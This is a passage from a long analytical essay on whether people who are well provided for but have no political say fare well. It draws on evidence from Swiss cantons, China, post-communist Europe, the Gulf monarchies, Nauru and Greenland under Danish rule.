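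Frey and Stutzer think reverse causation, in which contented people create direct democracy, is unlikely because citizens began to win direct democratic rights in the mid-nineteenth century and the cantons' ranking changed fairly little between 1970 and 1996. But another factor, such as a region's culture, could have shaped these old institutions and also affect satisfaction today.

The survey was large, but for this question it contains only 26 cases, one for each canton. When Frey and Stutzer adjusted for this, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error fell from 5.1 to 3.1, which is still well beyond what chance would usually produce.

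### Residents who cannot vote

Frey and Stutzer suggest two reasons why direct democracy might make people more satisfied. Politicians whom voters can overrule may adopt policies closer to what voters want. People may also value taking part in a decision whatever its result, a benefit economists call *procedural utility*. A farmer who votes against a new road and loses may still prefer living somewhere she could vote on it. A good provider could work out what people want and adopt the same policies, but could not supply procedural utility without giving them a real say.

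Comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents helps separate the effect of having a political say from the effect of the resulting policies. Foreign residents live under the same cantonal policies but generally can't vote. Frey and Stutzer found that each point on the index of direct democratic rights raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and by 1.0 among foreigners. They attribute the difference, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain, to procedural utility.

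This result is too weak to rely on, though it would otherwise be the best evidence that having a political say benefits people beyond the policies it brings. The difference between citizens and foreigners was only 1.70 times its standard error, short of the 1.81 that Frey and Stutzer require even for their weakest level of significance. Foreigners may also benefit less from the policies themselves, because referendums bring policy closer to what Swiss voters want, and foreigners may want something different. This could make foreigners gain less than citizens even if nobody cared about voting itself.

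### French speakers and German speakers

French-speaking cantons have much weaker rights of initiative and referendum, averaging about 2.8 on the index compared with 4.7 in German-speaking cantons. French speakers also report lower life satisfaction. If they do so for cultural reasons, direct democracy will appear to make people happier even if it has no effect.

Frey and Stutzer adjusted for each canton's main language and still found a significant effect. In *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society* (2005), the economist Justina Fischer reanalysed the 1992 survey and also used a newer survey of the same 3,301 people, repeated every year from 2000 to 2002. The table shows her estimates of the effect of one index point, in the statistical model's own units, with z-scores in brackets.

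| Adjusted for language of | 1992 survey | 2000–2002 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.080 (2.91) | 0.049 (2.55) |
| Canton | 0.050 (1.98) | 0.019 (0.69) |
| Local community (1992) or household (2000–2002) | 0.042 (1.58) | −0.009 (−0.35) |
| Both canton and community or household | 0.041 (1.77) | 0.008 (0.29) |

In the older survey, about half of the effect remains after all the adjustments and is borderline statistically significant, but almost none remains in the newer survey. The published version of this research, *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008), concludes that direct democracy has no robust relationship with life satisfaction once language is taken into account, and that it makes no difference within language groups.

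The re-analysis removes most of the support for a benefit but doesn't rule one out. About 61% of the variation in direct democracy is between language groups, so adjusting for language leaves little variation to compare. In the newer survey, with both adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, which includes the 0.049 that Fischer found without adjusting for language. The true interval is probably wider, because her model for this survey did not account for people in the same canton sharing the same rules.

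*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) partly avoided the problem by also counting how often each canton held votes. Geneva votes often despite its weak formal rights, and across the cantons the number of votes has little to do with language. Using data from a 2006 survey of 5,565 people, Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter ran twelve models that adjusted for different combinations of language, religion and cantonal finances. None showed that having the rights or using them substantially benefited life satisfaction.

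Frequent voting did seem to make people more satisfied with Swiss democracy. Their satisfaction was 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, with twelve ballot measures a year than with one. But satisfaction with democracy was barely correlated with life satisfaction (0.09). Stadelmann-Steffen told Swissinfo that the findings linking direct democracy to happiness were "not really robust".

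Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter point out that foreigners were more satisfied than citizens with Swiss democracy, though less satisfied with their lives. They therefore doubt Frey and Stutzer's account of procedural utility. This is weak evidence against it, because Frey and Stutzer's argument depends on how much each group's life satisfaction rises with stronger democratic rights. Foreigners may rate Swiss democracy highly because they compare it with the government of the country they left.

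Even a flawless Swiss study would have limited bearing on people with no political say, because it would compare people with a large say to people with a slightly larger one. Citizens of Geneva, for example, elect their canton's government and vote in national referendums. Gaining a first vote may affect life satisfaction far more than gaining additional referendums.

### Feeling free and being free

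Political rights vary much more between countries than between regions, but so do other influences on life satisfaction. Fischer describes studies of about forty countries in which people in more democratic countries were happier, but the relationship was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for national income. In a 1998 survey of 28 countries, the relationship remained after adjustment for income, language and religion, and it was stronger where democracy was long established.

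How free people feel predicts life satisfaction more consistently. In a 2008 paper, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found that happiness had risen in 45 of 52 countries from 1981 to 2007. They argued that economic growth, democracy and social tolerance had made people feel freer to choose how to live, and that this feeling had made them happier. If they are right, democracy improves wellbeing largely by increasing people's sense of personal control. A ruler who gave people the same sense of control without elections might then achieve much of the same result.

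In *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, Fischer and Boer (2011) compared the effects of money and autonomy. They combined studies of distress, anxiety and burnout covering 420,599 people in 63 societies. People in more individualist countries reported fewer of these problems, and individualism predicted them better than national wealth did. They suggest that wealth may improve wellbeing only by making societies more individualist.

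The study measures autonomy as a set of cultural values, such as encouraging people to follow their own ideas, and not as political rights, so it is better evidence that personal control matters than that voting does. One of its autonomy scales also partly reflects how happy people say they are, which builds in some of the link between autonomy and happiness. Rich countries also tend to be individualist, so it is difficult to separate the effects of wealth and individualism.

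The World Happiness Report ranks countries by how people rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). In the latest edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) uses six factors to explain the differences between countries. One is self-reported freedom to make life choices. None of the six measures elections or political rights.

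Felt freedom and political freedom can differ widely. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that in the median country 82% of adults are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, up from 71% two decades ago. Over the same period, the research organisation Freedom House recorded a steady decline in political rights and civil liberties. More than 90% of people in Vietnam, Cambodia and two Gulf monarchies say they are satisfied with their freedom, compared with 48% in democratic Greece. Gallup suggests that its question measures everyday freedom more than political rights, and that people in repressive countries may feel pressure to answer positively.

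A correlation between two self-reports can be misleading, since a cheerful person may rate both her freedom and her life highly. Countries may also differ in how readily people choose high numbers. Gallup's question makes this worse by asking how *satisfied* people are with their freedom, which is close to asking how satisfied they are with life. The answers may also partly reflect income, since Gallup finds that people who feel satisfied with their freedom tend to live in countries where few struggle on their incomes.

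Researchers can remove the effect of individual mood by asking some people about freedom and others in the same country about their lives. Fischer and Boer did something similar by taking their measures of culture and distress from different studies. This approach doesn't remove national differences in how people answer surveys, and it can't show whether freedom makes people satisfied or a satisfying life makes them feel free. Neither seems to have happened in Cambodia, where people report great freedom but rate their lives at only 4.5 out of 10, according to Helliwell and colleagues.

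### Adult health

Death records avoid the problems of self-reports. A 2019 study in *The Lancet* by the health policy researcher Thomas Bollyky and colleagues covered 170 countries from 1980 to 2016. Adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, was on average 3% higher ten years after countries became democracies. More democratic experience was also associated with fewer deaths from heart disease and traffic injuries. The relationship with chronic diseases and injuries disappeared when the researchers left free and fair elections out of their measure of democracy, which suggests that it depends on people being able to vote a government out.

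In 2020, several of the same researchers examined 17 countries that had started to become less democratic between 2000 and 2010. They compared each with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path until then, and found that health coverage improved less than expected.

These studies are better evidence of what governments do than of how people feel about having a say. Treating heart disease requires hospitals and years of medication, and governments that face elections seem to have more reason to pay for them. This partly supports the durability claim, though the end of a war or an increase in trade might lead to both freer elections and healthier adults.

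### China

China is hard to reconcile with the view that a political say matters most to wellbeing. Its people can't vote out their national government, but in a 2023 Ipsos poll, 91% of Chinese respondents described themselves as happy, the highest share of 32 countries. That online sample was more urban and better off than the population. Helliwell and colleagues rank China lower, at 65th of 147 countries, but its score of 6.07 is almost the same as those of Japan (6.13) and South Korea (6.04), which are democracies and considerably richer.

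Chinese respondents may not feel able to answer honestly. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with *list experiments*, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. A random half get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

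People in China probably have less to fear from admitting that they are unhappy than from criticising the Communist Party. But if one respondent in ten still overstated their life rating by three points, China's true average would be 0.3 points lower, at about 5.8, and the country would rank 79th, just behind Russia. It would be clearly below Japan but still more than a point above India, a poorer country where people choose their government. Overstated ratings could therefore explain some of China's score, but the overstatements would have to be very common or very large to explain most of it.

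For people who value agency, a better explanation of life satisfaction in China is that people there gained much more personal control over the past half-century. Many can now choose their job, move to another city or start a business, which their grandparents could not do. Their political say did not grow in the same way. This fits the view that personal control matters more to life satisfaction than voting. But incomes also rose enormously over the same decades, which may account for much of the satisfaction.

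### After communism

Communist governments in eastern Europe had guaranteed jobs and provided cheap housing and childcare. After 1989 most of the region's people could vote in competitive elections for the first time in decades, but they lost much of this support while factories closed and prices soared.

The economist Richard Easterlin found in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that life satisfaction in formerly communist countries fell sharply along with national income in the early 1990s. It should have risen if the vote were the main thing people had been missing. By 2005, income per person was on average about 25% higher than at the start of the 1990s, but life satisfaction had typically only returned to its starting level. People were more satisfied with their material standard of living and less satisfied with their work, health and family life. The crisis was severe enough in some places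 to show in death records, and Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994.

In eastern Europe, gaining a vote did not make up for losing a secure job, at least in the first few years. The vote may still have helped, because nobody knows how much worse people would have felt if they had lost their jobs under the old regime. China offers a rough comparison. In 2012 Easterlin and colleagues found that Chinese life satisfaction also fell in the 1990s, even though consumption was growing quickly, and later recovered. At the time, state firms were laying off millions of workers who had expected a job and benefits for life. China held no free elections, so the similar decline there makes it likely that lost security, rather than democracy, caused most of the unhappiness in eastern Europe.

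Eastern Europe has since recovered strongly. Helliwell and colleagues report that most of the 21 countries whose ratings have risen by at least a point since 2006–2010 are in central and eastern Europe. Czechia now ranks just above the United States. The median share of people satisfied with their freedom also rose, from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025, across 29 formerly communist countries surveyed by Gallup.

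The timing does not suggest that elections alone made people feel free. Twenty years after the first free votes, only about half of the people in the typical country in this group were satisfied with their freedom, and most of the improvement came later, as living standards rose. Satisfaction also did not depend on staying democratic. Kazakhstan, where no opposition has ever won power in an election, scores 6.63 in Helliwell and colleagues' ranking, higher than the 6.41 for Estonia, a much richer country and one of the region's most successful democracies.

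## Rentier states: the Gulf monarchies and Nauru

The countries that come closest to providing well for people who have no political say are the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Oil pays for much of their governments, as it does in Kazakhstan. For about fifty years, Gulf citizens have had free schools and hospitals, cheap fuel and electricity, and a good chance of a government job, under ruling families they can't vote out.

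### How oil money is supposed to buy quiet

The economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea of a rentier state in 1970, using Iran as his example, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in *The Rentier State* (1987). Most governments depend on taxes, so they need their people to be productive and reasonably willing to pay. A rentier government gets its money from foreigners who buy its oil. Pumping the oil takes few workers, so the government can leave its people untaxed and spend part of the income on them. *What Money Can't Buy* (Mitchell and Gengler, 2018) describes the resulting "rentier bargain", in which the state provides welfare and citizens who are satisfied with it have less desire to change the political system.

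The word "bargain" is misleading, since citizens never had a chance to refuse. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) reports that theorists also expect rulers to use oil income to buy out rich merchants, win over independent associations and fund the forces that suppress dissent. All of these methods keep people quiet, so a quiet population may be content, bought off or afraid.

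Luciani thought that unequal shares would not disturb the arrangement. A Kuwaiti who considers his land allotment too small could spend years organising other disappointed people, at some risk to himself, but he would nearly always do better to ask a well-placed cousin to put in a word for him. If everyone reasons this way, a country could be full of dissatisfied people who never act together.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil really keeps autocrats in power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and religion. He found some support for the rentier bargain and for greater spending on repression. He also suggested that oil makes a country rich without bringing the education and specialised jobs that help people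 organise. (Some writers on AI predict a similar effect from machine labour, which they call the "intelligence curse".)

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries with and without it. Most of the Gulf's ruling families, for instance, already held power under British protection before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and did not generally find that they became less democratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. They found that oil made autocracies less likely to become democratic from then on. If they are right, oil money preserves autocracies when the government controls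 it, as the theory predicts.

### How Gulf citizens rate their lives

*High Life Ratings Set GCC States Apart in Arab World*, a 2011 Gallup report by Crabtree, is still among the best sources on how Gulf nationals see their lives. A median of 44% of nationals in five of the six Gulf monarchies were "thriving", compared with 43% in 35 high-income countries. Gallup counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at least 7 out of 10 and expect to rate it at least 8 in five years.

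Kuwait was the median of the five countries. The National's *Emiratis strive to thrive as conditions provide rosy picture* (2011) puts the UAE at 63%, Qatar at 56%, Saudi Arabia at 43% and Bahrain at 27%. This order roughly follows the share of people who said they lived comfortably on their income, which was about half of Emiratis and Qataris and 19% of Bahrainis. It doesn't follow how much political say people had, because Kuwait had by far the strongest parliament and ranked third.

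Five countries are too few to establish much, but 63% of Emiratis were thriving, which would be hard to explain if having no say did great damage to life ratings. But Emiratis and Qataris were richer than most people in rich democracies, so perhaps they should have rated their lives even higher. Life ratings also depend partly on expectations, and Gallup did the interviews in 2009 and 2010, well before oil prices crashed in 2014.

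Most newer figures mix nationals with migrants. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* shows that its 2024 samples in the UAE and Saudi Arabia included migrants who could complete an interview in Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu. In Oman the languages were Arabic, Bengali, English and Malayalam. The table adds recent results from Helliwell and colleagues, People Matters' *High engagement and low stress position Gulf workplaces as global standouts*, Semafor's *‘No problems’ in UAE, one third of residents say* (2026) and the Doha Institute's *Arab Index 2024/2025 In Brief*.

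| Measure | Result | Whom it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average life rating from 0 to 10, 2023–2025 | UAE 6.82, Saudi Arabia 6.82, Kuwait 6.54, Oman 6.20 | Nationals and migrants who speak a survey language |
| Employees who are thriving, 2026 report | UAE 55%, Oman 52%, Saudi Arabia 51%, Kuwait 50% | People with jobs, including migrants |
| People who name no national problem, 2026 | UAE 32%, the highest of 107 countries | Residents, including migrants |
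| People who think their country is heading in the right direction, 2024–2025 | 86% on average in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar | Citizens |

Helliwell and colleagues rank the UAE 21st in the world, two places above the United States, but this is very weak evidence about Emiratis because only about one resident in nine is a citizen. If Emiratis rated their lives one point higher than other residents did, they would raise the national average by only about 0.1. The Saudi figure is more useful because citizens make up more than half of the population there. The ranking omits Qatar, which scored 6.37 in 2018, lower than its poorer neighbours, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is the relationship between money and happiness* (2018).

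The figures for employees leave out people without jobs, who include many of the citizens most likely to be unhappy. The Doha Institute's survey is therefore the best recent evidence on citizens. Only 8% of its Gulf respondents said their household income didn't cover basic needs, and only 8% wanted to emigrate, compared with more than a third in Egypt and Sudan and in the countries from Palestine to Iraq.

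The same survey gives a reason to doubt how freely people answered. Asked whether the state represents all citizens equally, 69% of Saudis said yes, 3% said it favours some groups, and 27% gave no answer. In Kuwait, 37% said it favours some groups and only 1% gave no answer. Kuwaitis had been used to open political argument in an elected parliament, which the emir suspended in 2024. Saudis probably think less well of the state than their answers suggest. As in China, this problem should affect life ratings less, but it may still affect them.

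### Longer lives and more diabetes

Provision greatly improved people's health. Life expectancy in Saudi Arabia rose from the mid-forties around 1960 to the late seventies today. But diabetes also became common. The International Diabetes Federation estimated in 2021 that it affected about 25% of adults in Kuwait, 20% in Qatar and 16% in the UAE, compared with about 10% worldwide.

Idle abundance may contribute to diabetes in these countries, but diet, ancestry and city life could account for much of it. Migrants do most of the physical work, while citizens mostly work at desks, travel by car in fierce heat and have plenty of cheap food. However, the Federation's estimates were also high for Egypt (about 21%) and Pakistan (about 31%), which have far less money to give away and where the same three factors could explain much of the disease.

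The disease has no obvious link to the lack of a vote. Autocrats can even act against it quickly, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia and the UAE both introduced a 50% tax on sugary soft drinks.

### Money and fairness in Qatar

Mitchell and Gengler tested Luciani's view of inequality in Qatar, the richest of the rentier states. If unfairness bothers people even there, it should bother them almost anywhere. They used a nationally representative survey of Qatari citizens to measure two kinds of perceived unfairness: favouritism towards groups, including foreigners over citizens, and *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get benefits. People who perceived more of either were less satisfied with what the state gave them, whatever their actual wealth.

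MERIP's *Collective Frustration But No Collective Action in Qatar* (2013) indicates the size of the effect, using a February 2013 survey that Mitchell led. Qataris who thought wasta mattered little were 20% more likely to be "very satisfied" with their economic situation than those with the same household income who thought it mattered a lot. The survey also described a Qatari family with three children, an income of $100,000 a year, a Land Cruiser and summer holidays in Europe. Only 22% of respondents thought this family was doing "very well", and 36% rated its situation as moderate or worse.

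The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who feel short of money may be quicker to see favouritism. Fairness is also separate from having a say, since a ruler could publish clear rules for land allotments and follow them without holding an election. So the Qatari results show that people can be dissatisfied despite generous provision, but not that they are dissatisfied because they lack power.

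Other answers in the 2013 survey bear more directly on power. Only 42% of Qataris thought changes to the school system should be left to the authorities, and most wanted more of a say. Many were unhappy with the schools, so they may have wanted a say mainly to improve them. The survey also found that 77% wanted the state to spend more at home, at a time when it was spending heavily on foreign conflicts.

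### Complaint, consultation and protest

Gulf citizens have a good deal of control over their personal lives. They can choose a career, start a company, travel and run their families largely as they like, which may be why Gallup finds high satisfaction with freedom in two of the monarchies. Women have had less control. Until 2019, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to get a passport.

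Many rulers also hold a *majlis*, an open audience at which citizens can ask for help or complain, and most of the countries have advisory councils. Qatar's state radio had a daily two-hour programme on which callers complained about pensions, exams and the quality of the local fish, and the hosts promised to raise these complaints with the authorities. Some callers later reported that the authorities had solved their problem. Rulers can learn what people want through such arrangements, which answers part of Mill's worry about a despot who can't follow everything, but callers can't make the authorities act.

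In 2013, a newspaper columnist called on Qatari parents to keep their children at home for a day to protest school fees and a shortage of places. The day before the planned boycott, the education minister met school operators and agreed to limited changes, and the boycott didn't happen. The Supreme Education Council, chaired by the emir, then reversed the minister's concessions.

Bahrain is the main exception to the quiet. In 2011 huge crowds demanded political change, and the protests continued until Saudi troops arrived to help suppress them. Gengler and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Gengler in which Bahrainis' political views depended mainly on whether they were Sunni or Shia, and much less on their economic circumstances. This suggests that the uprising wasn't mainly a response to meagre benefits, as rentier theory might propose because Bahrain is one of the poorer monarchies.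 The ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, and benefits seem to have won little loyalty from people who thought the state belonged to another group.

Hertog (2023), in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*, says that the uprising aimed mainly at changing the regime but also drew on a long tradition of protest by young people without decent work. He finds that most demonstrations across the region have had economic motives, and that protesters usually demand government jobs or help getting better-paid private ones.

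Luciani returned to the subject in a review of Nimah Mazaheri's *Hydrocarbon Citizens* (2024), published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The book uses opinion polls to explain why people in Gulf oil states are so politically quiet. Luciani still thinks that living on oil income explains much of this, but he also points to propaganda, surveillance and harsh punishment of even mild dissent, and he questions whether respondents felt safe to speak freely. Gulf rulers sharply restricted political debate after 2011, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed their citizens were fully content.

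### When the money runs short

Oil prices collapsed in 2014. According to Gengler and colleagues, most Gulf governments cut energy subsidies, which raised the price of fuel, water and electricity, and the six countries agreed on a value-added tax. Saudi Arabia introduced the tax at 5% in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020. Gulf citizens did not vote on any of the cuts, though Kuwait's parliament resisted several.

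The most valuable benefit, a secure government job, was already disappearing. Since the oil boom of 1973, most male citizens had come to expect one sooner or later. Such promises are expensive, and in Kuwait public wages and subsidies took 71% of the budget in 2020/21, according to Noria Research. Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil money per citizen and growing populations, stopped hiring enough people to keep the promise.

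Governments mostly protected the people they already employed, so the burden fell on the young. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that these young citizens have become a new social class of outsiders who must compete with low-paid migrants for private jobs. The median government wage for citizens was 59% higher than the median private wage in Bahrain in 2022, and the average was 45% higher in Saudi Arabia in 2020. More than a third of Bahrainis in private jobs earned less than about $930 a month.

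Citizens who miss out on a government job can still find other work. Saudi Arabia's statistics office reported that unemployment among citizens fell from nearly 13% in 2018 to 7% at the end of 2024, as more of them, especially women, took private-sector jobs. Some young Saudis in these jobs may end up with more control over their lives than their parents had, even though the state provides less for them.

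To study what citizens most want to keep, Gengler and colleagues ran a 2016 experiment in which 812 Qataris chose repeatedly between random pairs of items in the state budget. Respondents were about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a pair that included health or education, and 24 points less likely to choose one that included involvement in regional crises. In a second experiment about benefits, people prioritized free education, healthcare and utilities, and put much less weight on marriage allowances or on paying no taxes.

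When the researchers asked another group in 2017 to pick the least bad way to close the budget deficit, 27% rejected every option. Middle-aged people on lower incomes were especially likely to do so. They had gained less from the boom years and had little time left to make up a loss.

These choices show one disadvantage of having no say, even for people whom the state provides for very well. Qatar's rulers were spending heavily on foreign crises, which their citizens ranked last among uses of public money. The spending did not endanger free schooling, so it probably did ordinary families little harm, but similar spending might do more harm in a poorer country.

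### Has provision lasted?

The Gulf record counts partly against the durability claim. The benefits and the monarchies have both survived for half a century, through wars and two severe falls in the oil price, despite decades of predictions that the monarchies would collapse. Citizens still get free schooling and healthcare, and none of the six countries taxes personal income, though Oman plans to start taxing high earners in 2028. Elected governments in southern Europe also protected older workers and left young people to bear much of the hardship of a crisis.

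But Gulf citizens have some power, because their rulers fear revolt. After the Arab uprisings began, Gulf rulers ordered a costly expansion of public employment (LSE, 2014). Qatar had no protests, yet in September 2011 it raised public salaries for its nationals by 60%, and by 120% in the police and military. Saudi Arabia cut civil servants' allowances in 2016 and restored them seven months later after widespread grumbling. In each case, rulers increased or restored provision when discontent looked dangerous, much as Mill would have expected. The Gulf is therefore not evidence of how long rulers would provide for people they had no reason to fear.

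The pattern of cuts in Bahrain also fits Mill's principle. Money was short, but the government also chose which citizens would bear the cuts. The hiring freeze first hit mostly Shia citizens, who had the least influence, and only later most young Sunnis. Security forces, which recruit almost entirely from Sunnis, account for 55% of the public wage bill. Hertog calculates that cutting the public payroll by a tenth would free enough money to pay every Bahraini in a private job 1,400 dinars (about $3,700) a year.

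### The people outside the bargain

Migrants are the majority in several of these countries, and they share the citizens' exclusion from politics but not their abundance. In *Arab Gulf States* (2014), Hertog writes that private employers have more or less open access to cheap, easily controlled migrant labour. Under the usual sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depends on one employer, who may be able to stop him from changing jobs. A Nepali builder in Doha may live in a dormitory and send most of his wages home. He has less control over his life than almost any Qatari, and the state can deport him if he joins a strike.

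Most migrants chose to come, usually because they could earn several times what they would at home. Those who did badly often left, and surveys miss them. Migrants' life ratings therefore can't show what it is like to be born into their position.

Migrants also make the citizens' comfort possible, because they build the houses, clean the hospitals and raise many of the children at wages that citizens would refuse. The Gulf therefore shows only that a privileged part of a society can live on provision. Hertog (2025) notes that labour organisations representing young citizens have begun to show solidarity with migrants. They have a practical reason to do so, since employers who must treat migrants better have less reason to prefer them to citizens.

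### Nauru

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once consisted largely of phosphate, a valuable fertiliser. Australia, Britain and New Zealand governed it between the world wars and again from 1947 as a United Nations trust territory. Their joint company sold the phosphate cheaply to Australian and New Zealand farmers and paid Nauruans a small royalty. Since mining was destroying the island, Australia offered in the early 1960s to resettle everyone on Curtis Island, off Queensland. The Nauruans refused in 1964, mainly because they would have had to become Australians and give up hope of independence.

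Nauru became independent in 1968, bought the phosphate business for A$21 million and took full control of it in 1970. By the mid-1970s its income per person was among the highest in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax and got free healthcare and schooling, and most of those who worked had government jobs. Migrants from Kiribati, Tuvalu and China did much of the mining.

Nauruans' health was terrible. Paul Zimmet and colleagues found in the mid-1970s that about a third of adults had diabetes, one of the highest rates ever recorded. Men's life expectancy was about fifty, and traffic accidents killed many of the young. Imported food, cars and little need to work probably contributed. But the International Diabetes Federation's 2021 estimates of diabetes rates were similar for Nauru (23%) and Kiribati (22%), which never had such wealth. Pacific islanders who eat imported food seem to be at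 high risk of diabetes whether they are rich or poor.

The money didn't last either. Nauru's main trust fund held about A$1.3 billion in 1991, or roughly A$180,000 for each of the country's 7,000 or so citizens. By 2002 only about A$140 million was left. The government had spent far beyond its income, borrowed against the fund, run an airline at a heavy loss and put money into bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The phosphate was nearly exhausted. In 2004 creditors took the country's property in Melbourne, and the government often couldn't pay its employees. Nauru came to depend on aid and on fees Australia paid it to detain asylum seekers.

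Nauruans elected the parliament that did this, so their ill health and lost savings can't be effects of having no say. They are better evidence about the effects of sudden unearned wealth. The collapse also weakens any simple version of the durability claim, because having a vote did not protect Nauruans' provision. The vote may have given them little control, since ministers ran the trust and citizens could learn little about its accounts. When Nauru set up a new trust fund in 2015, it gave up some self-government to make its savings safer, by giving foreign donors seats on the committee that runs the fund.

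Norway fared far better with its oil, which companies found in 1969. The country was already a prosperous democracy with a competent civil service, and its people kept working and paying high taxes. The state's oil fund is now worth about $2 trillion, or some $350,000 per person, and governments of different parties have mostly followed a rule of spending only the expected return, about 3% a year. Norwegians rate their lives at 7.24, higher than people in any of the Gulf states in Helliwell and colleagues' ranking, but they were doing so well before oil that democracy alone can't explain the gap. Saving oil money doesn't require democracy either, since Kuwait set up its first investment fund in 1953 and has now saved more per citizen than Norway.

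## Colonial administrations that provided: Greenland, Pacific islands and the Guaraní missions

Most colonial governments took far more from the people they ruled than they gave them. They seized land, forced people to work and exported what the colony produced, much as the phosphate company did on Nauru. Those colonies can't show how people fare when they are well provided for but have no political say, because their people lost their livelihoods too. The useful cases are the few colonies whose rulers spent heavily on people's health, housing or schooling. Most of these were small or remote and earned little, and their rulers kept them for other reasons, such as military bases, religious duty or reputation. Greenland is the best documented of them.

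### What Denmark built in Greenland

Greenland was a Danish colony from 1721 until 1953. In 1950 Denmark began a programme to raise living standards there towards Danish levels. Sørensen (2006), in *Denmark-Greenland in the twentieth Century*, writes that the aim was to improve Greenlanders' lives rather than to create opportunities for Danes. Yearly Danish spending rose from about 20 million kroner in 1948 to 100 million in 1958. The money paid for schools, harbours, power stations and nearly 700 hospital beds, and by 1963 builders had put up 2,950 houses.

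Health in Greenland improved quickly in the 1950s. In 1950 tuberculosis caused 32% of deaths, and 25 people in every 1,000 died each year. By 1960 it caused 5% of deaths, and the overall death rate had fallen to 8.3 per 1,000. These figures imply that the death rate from tuberculosis fell by 95%, from about 8 per 1,000 people to 0.4. Over the same decade, infant deaths fell from 150 to 68 per 1,000 births. New antibiotics explain much of the improvement, but it also took money to buy them and to employ the doctors and nurses who gave them out along a vast and thinly populated coast.

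### Who made the decisions

A new constitution made Greenland part of Denmark in 1953. Greenlanders became citizens with equal rights, as Beukel, Jensen and Rytter describe in *Phasing out the Colonial Status of Greenland, 1945-54*, but they had no vote in the referendum that approved the constitution. They gained two of the 179 seats in the Danish parliament and also elected a provincial council. The government had to consult the council on laws that concerned only Greenland but did not have to follow its advice. According to Sørensen, a few senior civil servants decided each winter what to build the following summer, and Danish workers did most of the building.

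Denmark also wanted people to leave small settlements for towns with ice-free harbours, where services would be cheaper to provide and fish factories could run all year. Officials ruled out force, but they could refuse to invest in the places they wanted people to leave. The provincial council agreed with the policy in principle but objected to some of its results. In 1952 one member, Frederik Lynge, complained that lack of investment could make people who would rather stay move. The council asked Copenhagen to let the settlement of Aappillattoq continue, but Copenhagen did not agree until 1955.

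Greenlanders also lost standing at work. Between 1930 and 1958 their share of leading positions fell from 49% to 25%, and their share of skilled jobs from 92% to 28%. From 1964 the law set civil servants' pay partly by place of birth, so a Greenlander could earn less than a Dane in the same post. In a survey by a Danish research committee, many ordinary Greenlanders felt ignored and disadvantaged. Sørensen calls them "spectators" to the development of their own society.

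However, Greenlandic politicians mostly wanted the programme to go faster. In 1959 the council asked for more influence and for conditions closer to those in Denmark, including equal pay. Greenlanders had little control over the policy, but their representatives shared its main goals. Opposition to those goals grew later. In 1972 more than 70% of Greenland's voters rejected membership of the European Common Market, but Greenland had to join because the Danish electorate as a whole voted in favour. Brøsted and Gulløv's *Recent Trends and Issues in the Political Development of Greenland* quotes a committee of Greenlandic politicians who described the feeling of "standing outside the door" when others made decisions. Greenland gained home rule in 1979 and left the European Community in 1985.

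### The rise in suicide

Suicide was rare in colonial Greenland but became one of the main causes of death after colonial rule ended. The table draws on *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015).

| Period | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | How Greenland was governed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1901–1930 | 2.4 | Danish colony |
| 1951–1954 | 0.5 | Colony, then part of Denmark from 1953 |
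| 1960–1964 | 14.4 | Part of Denmark |
| 1970–1974 | 28.3 | Part of Denmark |
| 1975–1979 | 45.0 | Part of Denmark, with home rule from 1979 |
| 1980–1984 | 96.5 | Home rule |
| 1985–1989 | 117.2 | Home rule |
| 1995–1999 | 100.3 | Home rule |
| 2000–2004 | 91.2 | Home rule |

Greenland's age-adjusted suicide rate rose from 28.7 per 100,000 people in the early 1970s to 120.5 in the late 1980s. It was still 81 in 2015–2018, several times Denmark's rate. Early records may have missed some cases, but that can't explain a rise from one recorded suicide in all of the 1950s to 52 a year in the late 1980s. Men aged 20 to 24 were at the greatest risk.

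Even so, provision saved far more lives than were lost to suicide. At its peak, the suicide rate was about one-seventh of the 1950 death rate from tuberculosis. Anyone who looked only at overall mortality would have judged the Danish programme a great success and missed the catastrophic rise in suicide among young people.

### Was exclusion the cause?

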